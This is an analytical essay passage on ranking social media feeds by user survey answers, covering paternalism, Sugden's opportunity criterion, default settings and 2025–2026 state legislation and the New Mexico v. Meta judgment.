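A platform that ranks by survey answers doesn't need its own theory of the good life. If people say gossip videos are worth their time, those videos rank higher, whatever the platform's staff think of gossip. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argued for soft paternalism in their book *Nudge*, proposed a similar test, that an intervention should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

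A platform can't avoid the problem by going back to a neutral feed either, because every feed has to put something first. A newest-first feed favours the accounts that post most often. An engagement ranking favours whatever people find hard to resist. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this can mean satisfying system 1's preferences at system 2's expense. An article in Lawfare similarly describes recommenders as exploiting short-term impulses instead of serving people's long-term interests. On this view, the engagement feed already favoured what Lena wants at midnight over what she wants at noon, and a survey gives her considered opinion some weight too.

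Figures from Meta show how much a default can matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 internal document, quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit, about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. If the two groups were alike, about a third of users would have kept whichever setting Meta picked.

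However, engagement isn't all impulse. In *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, published by Tech Policy Press, Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop paper's authors, argued that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is a good reason to keep some engagement signals in the ranking, but they still aren't neutral. Many of the students in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues used TikTok and would still have paid for everyone to leave it.

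### The decisions a platform still makes

Users supply the answers, but the platform makes most of the other decisions.

If the platform asks only whether the pranks were worth Lena's time, it has decided that her approval matters more than her enjoyment. That decision overrides the ends of someone who opens the app just to laugh. Asking "Was this what the title led you to expect?" would correct people's means, because anyone who picks a video wants to get the video they picked. Meta's question about returning neither overrides ends nor corrects means if the company chooses it because it predicts retention.

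The timing of a survey affects which of Lena's opinions the platform counts. If it asks the next morning, her answer will also reflect how tired she is. If she hadn't expected to be tired, that answer can correct her means. If she knew she would be tired and stayed up anyway, the platform is ranking her morning opinion above her midnight one, which overrides the ends she had at midnight. Asking only at midnight favors the midnight opinion instead. Kuaishou's seven-second rule excludes people who have barely seen the video. This affects whose answers count, but it neither corrects means nor overrides ends.

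YouTube's valued watchtime did not count time spent on three-star videos. Someone who plays three-star videos while ironing may want exactly that, and this cut-off applies a standard they didn't set. If YouTube set the cut-off to protect people from mediocre videos, it was mildly overriding their ends. Bakhshi and colleagues dropped the middle answers because their model worked better without them, so their choice was neither kind of paternalism. A platform could make a cut-off less arbitrary by setting it at each user's usual rating.

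**The weight on satisfaction relative to engagement.** If the recommender gives satisfaction no weight, Lena gets pranks every night, and if it gives satisfaction a very large weight, she never sees them, whatever she clicks. Suppose she would like ten minutes of pranks and then bed. A moderate weight may correct her means by giving her the evening she intended, while removing pranks altogether would override her ends. Her answer that one compilation wasn't worth her time doesn't show whether she wants fewer pranks or none, because it is about that video, not the mix.

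Facebook weakened its demotion of posts that users considered "bad for the world" after a test in which people opened the app less often. This veto, based on app visits, protected the company's traffic, so it was not paternalistic about either means or ends. But it meant that users' survey answers counted only as long as acting on them did not reduce visits. A veto based on well-being could be paternalistic. If a platform rejected a feed because it made people unhappy, it would correct the means of users who had expected the feed to cheer them up, and override the ends of users who wanted grim news and knew how it would affect their mood.

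The claim that the verdict is the user's own is weakest when predictions are applied to people who never answered a survey. Answers are so rare that nearly every decision depends on a prediction, and many of those predictions are for people like Dana, who have never given one. Other people's answers can still correct her choice of means. If most viewers say that a video never gives the recipe in its title, that is as useful to Dana as a friend's warning. But if most people with similar histories call celebrity gossip a waste of time, and Dana loves it, the model may lower it in her feed and override her ends.

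Engagement predictions also rely on what other users did, but they can adapt to Dana faster because she clicks every day and may not see a survey for months.

### Questions chosen to justify a demotion

A platform can also decide which posts it wants to demote and then look for a survey question that supports demoting them. Cunningham and colleagues report that surveys can make some demotions look more legitimate, and that platforms can experiment with wording to find "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention".

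Suppose a team has a misinformation classifier and wants to show fewer of the posts it flags, but doesn't want to be accused of deciding what is true. The team tests twenty survey questions and keeps the one whose answers best match the classifier. It then trains a model to predict answers to that question, ranks posts lower when the predicted answers are poor, and announces that it is listening to users. Most of the posts that move down are ones the team already wanted to lower.

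Something like this may have happened with Facebook's "good for the world" question. Former employees have claimed that the company chose it because its answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. This claim is second-hand, since Cunningham and colleagues repeat it from a 2023 post. They also quote an internal document from 2020 that described the question as "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". The document confirms that Facebook planned to use the answers to demote posts, but doesn't explain why the company preferred this wording to others.

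The same procedure can also be innocent. Survey researchers routinely check a new question against an established measure, and a question about harmful posts would be suspect if its answers were unrelated to other signs of harm. The test is whether the answers could have changed Facebook's plan, so that it would have left the flagged posts alone if users had called them good for the world. Outsiders could judge this better if companies published the wordings they rejected as well as the one they kept.

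Whatever Facebook's reasons for the wording, demoting a post because it harms other people isn't paternalism. If a platform shows fewer election hoaxes to someone who enjoys them so that she doesn't pass them on, it is restricting her for the sake of others, as a noise rule restricts people who like loud music at night. To justify that, the platform needs evidence of harm and some authority to act on it. Her satisfaction with the hoaxes is irrelevant, and a poll of other users doesn't obviously give the platform that authority. Some cases are mixed, since a video promoting a false cancer cure endangers both the person who watches it and anyone she sends it to.

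### Sugden's defence of opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden would object to the search for what is really best for Lena. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he defends consumer sovereignty without assuming that people's choices are consistent. Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices should determine what is provided to them.

Sugden's criterion judges an arrangement by what it allows people to choose. In its simplest form, one set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set and something extra. Nobody has to know which option she prefers or whether she would pick the same one at different times, and she is responsible for what she does with her options.

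The paper includes a model of an economy in which rational traders compete to make money from consumers who aren't rational. In equilibrium, this economy satisfies the opportunity criterion. Roughly, if people would accept an offer that some trader could afford to make, another trader can profit by making it, so competition ensures that someone does. Social media fits this model poorly because a rival app can copy TikTok's features but can't offer a student a campus where nobody uses TikTok.

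Sugden's main target is behavioural welfare economics, which tries to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Mitrouchev's *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference* describes it as the mainstream view of how behavioural economics should judge policy. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that most of this work implicitly assumes an "inner rational agent" that has no basis in psychology. This agent is supposed to have perfectly sensible preferences but be trapped inside a mind that makes mistakes, so a helpful planner only has to find out what the agent wants.

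The objection applies to surveys if a platform treats "not worth my time" as the view of Lena's true self and her clicks as noise. Her answer is also behaviour, which depends on the question's wording, the posts nearby and how rushed she is, and she may answer differently tomorrow. Sugden had also explored the rival approach himself. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered basing economic appraisal on how people feel instead of what they prefer.

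#### What the criterion implies for a feed

Two rankings of the same 1,000 posts would give Lena equal opportunity if scrolling took no time or effort. But if she only ever sees the top 50, each ranking shows her some posts that the other doesn't. Neither set contains the other, so the simple criterion doesn't rank them. A feed that lets her switch between the rankings gives her access to both sets. The criterion therefore supports letting her choose the objective, but it gives little guidance on which one should be the default.

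Defenders of behavioural policy press this last point because somebody has to set the default. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from Sunstein. Mary's default health plan is Bronze, which is cheap but covers less, and she is happy with it. In a parallel world, her default is the more generous Gold plan, and she is just as happy with that. Both defaults leave her better off as judged by herself, so her judgement can't settle which to use. It seems odd to forbid whoever sets the default to consider which plan would do her more good.

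In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, Sugden (2018) replied to Sunstein that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of its own test. Defenders of surveys can make a similar switch. "The user's own verdict" may mean the answer she tapped, or the answer she would give if she were rested, well informed and thinking ahead. The second answer would be more reliable, since the tapped one may be careless, but the platform has to imagine it instead of getting it from her.

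Another objection, from Christian Schubert, is that Sugden's criterion ignores people who want to develop themselves by limiting their future choices, as Lena does if she blocks the app after eleven. Sugden (2015) answered in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that a responsible agent can pursue self-development, and that wanting to constrain oneself is less common than Schubert suggests. How common it is among people who use feeds late at night would have to be measured. The criterion can still allow a lock that Lena chooses to use, since offering the lock gives her one more option.

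*Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. It draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people do well when they feel autonomous, capable and connected to others. A menu of forty feed settings gives people more opportunity but may still leave them feeling helpless. Sugden puts opportunity before welfare and before any ingredient of it, including people's perception of their own agency. That keeps planners from deciding which feelings matter, but it gives a platform no reason to prefer three clear settings to forty confusing ones.

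Sugden argues persuasively that there is no special reason to treat a survey answer as a person's real preference. But the criterion is much less useful for a default that most people will never change.

### Which remedies would help

Publishing the survey questions, the weights and the cut-offs would let people criticize most of the platform's decisions. It might also deter companies from choosing a question to justify a demotion. But a published weight is easy to misread, because its effect also depends on how much the prediction varies. Lena would learn little from a table of weights, although a researcher or journalist could explain it to her. Publication would also help creators who want to game the survey.

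A user's own consent is a stronger answer to the charge of paternalism. A platform could ask, "Would you like fewer videos of the kind you say aren't worth your time?" Someone who says yes has chosen to be steered, which removes most of the objection. A clause in the terms of service would count for less, since few people read it. Consent is harder to establish for a user who has never answered a survey but gets a feed based on other people's answers. To get that user's consent, the platform would have to ask about the objective itself.

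An easy opt-out makes a bad default less harmful, but a low opt-out rate doesn't prove that the default is good. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed in 2022. The rest may have liked it, or not thought about it. Internal Meta documents from the same year reported that young people rarely changed their settings and found the notification settings overwhelming. But when Meta hid like counts by default, about 65% of people turned them back on. So people will reject a default if they notice it and care enough.

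Letting users choose the objective goes furthest toward avoiding paternalism. A feed could offer "what I usually watch", "what I'm usually glad I watched" and "newest first". But few people use controls. One platform at the workshop showed that measures such as prompting people, or putting the control on each item, could raise use by as much as ten times. If 2% used a control before, a tenfold increase would still leave 80% on the default. A compulsory choice at sign-up would reach everyone, but new users don't yet know what the settings do, and Lena might choose differently at noon and at midnight.

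So the default remains important even with good controls. A platform could let a random sample of users try each objective for a month, then adopt as the default whichever one most of them chose to keep. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which researches technology policy, suggests in *Long-Term User Value* (2025) that small groups of users could study the choice intensively and platforms could apply their conclusions to everyone. Either method would make the default more legitimate than an engineer's guess. People in the minority would still get a feed that others had chosen, unless they changed it.

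### Who would define users' interests in law

American legislators have introduced nearly a hundred state and federal bills on algorithmic systems since 2023, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds*. A few recent bills would have platforms take account of what users say they want. In 2026, a court considered whether to order changes to a feed.

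| Measure | Status | What it would do to ranking | Who defines users' interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota disclosure law | In effect since July 2025 | Make platforms explain how they use "expressed preferences" | Legislators define a preference; platforms decide how to assess it |
| Alabama House Bill 171 | Introduced January 2026, now dead | Make platforms follow users' stated preferences | Each user |
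| Illinois Better Social Media Feeds Act | Introduced February 2026 | Make "long-term user value" the default objective | Platforms, using what users tell them |
| New Mexico's case against Meta | Judgment in August 2026; Meta says it will appeal | Nothing | The court, but only for certain protections for minors |

#### Minnesota and Alabama

The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions* describes an expressed preference as "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous". Time spent, comments and reshares don't count. A survey answer could qualify, though one given only to dismiss a pop-up is hardly "considered". It is less clear whether a predicted answer would qualify if the prediction relied on watch time. Under *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), platforms must publish how they assess these preferences and use them in ranking, including their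 weight relative to other signals. They must also describe experiments on 1,000 or more users and report the effects on content that people call high or low quality. These disclosure rules don't require platforms to give expressed preferences any weight.

A 2026 law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, goes further by barring large platforms from showing children aged 15 or younger feeds selected using their personal information, including their online history. The ban would normally cover a feed ranked by predicted survey answers, as it would an engagement feed. This is hard paternalism, though fewer people object to it when it protects children.

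The Alabama bill would have required platforms to let people state which kinds of items they wanted recommended or blocked, and to honour those requests, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions*. The institute complains that people often choose "hide" or "show more" and see no change. LegiScan's *AL HB171* (2026) lists the bill as dead. Of the measures in the table, the bill left the most to the user, but it would have done little for people who never use such controls.

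#### The Illinois bill

The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) comes closest to requiring survey-based ranking. It closely follows the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). Any feed that uses personal data would have to maximize one or more "long-term user value metrics" by default. Long-term user value means outcomes that fit the "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations" people have expressed to the platform. Both survey answers and predictions of those answers count as evidence of these preferences.

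The bill then defines the metrics as the ones "a covered online platform uses to measure long-term user value", so the platform picks them. Meta might argue that its question about returning qualifies, because people answer it deliberately and it is about the future. The state's Attorney General could add categories of user data and set rules for experiments, but the bill doesn't let that office choose the metrics. The Knight-Georgetown Institute left this open so that platforms could design their own methods. It presented the same idea of long-term user value to European policymakers in a brief (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025).

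Other parts of the bill would make a self-serving choice easier to spot. Platforms would have to:

- publish the goals and metrics by which they judge their ranking teams;
- keep a holdout group for at least 12 months and publish the results each year;
- pay for an annual independent audit of those results;
- avoid giving a worse service to people who change the default.

Platforms would also have to publish their weights, but only sorted into four groups by importance. Two signals in the top group could differ tenfold in influence and look the same to the public. The audit covers the experiments and how the platform reports them, so an auditor could confirm that a metric had risen without asking whether it was a good metric. *Long-Term User Value* suggests that outsiders survey people about whether they regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it. This would be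 a useful check, but it isn't in the bill.

Illinois lawmakers did pass a different bill in 2026. NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026) reports that parents would set a child's age on the device, and apps would then adjust features such as algorithmic feeds.

#### The New Mexico judgment

The alternative is for the government to define users' interests, which a New Mexico judge refused to do. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance by harming young people's mental health and exposing them to sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, but denied the state's requests about the design of its algorithms. Those requests were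 "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and would probably have violated the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that limits platforms' liability for what their users post.

The state had also asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid compared Meta to a polluting factory, an analogy Meta had introduced. An ordinary monitor checks whether known pollutants are within set limits. The state's monitor would also have decided which pollutants to test for, what level was acceptable, and whether the factory should make a different product. A regulator told to enforce "long-term user value" without a definition would have to make similar decisions.

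The judge was willing to set measurable limits. Users under 18 in New Mexico may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, about three hours a day. Meta must hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees otherwise, and stop most notifications at night and during school. It must also teach new teenage users how to reset their recommendations. This training helps teenagers pursue their own goals, while the time limit overrides the choice of a teenager who wants to stay longer. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures.

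In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026) argues that platforms should answer for their effects on the people most affected, not on a typical user. Lubin, who was an expert witness for the state, writes that the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram between 2020 and 2024. That is more than 130 hours a month, so the limit would cut their use by at least 30%. The Illinois bill would have platforms publish only aggregate results for each metric, and an average satisfaction score could rise while those teenagers became worse off.
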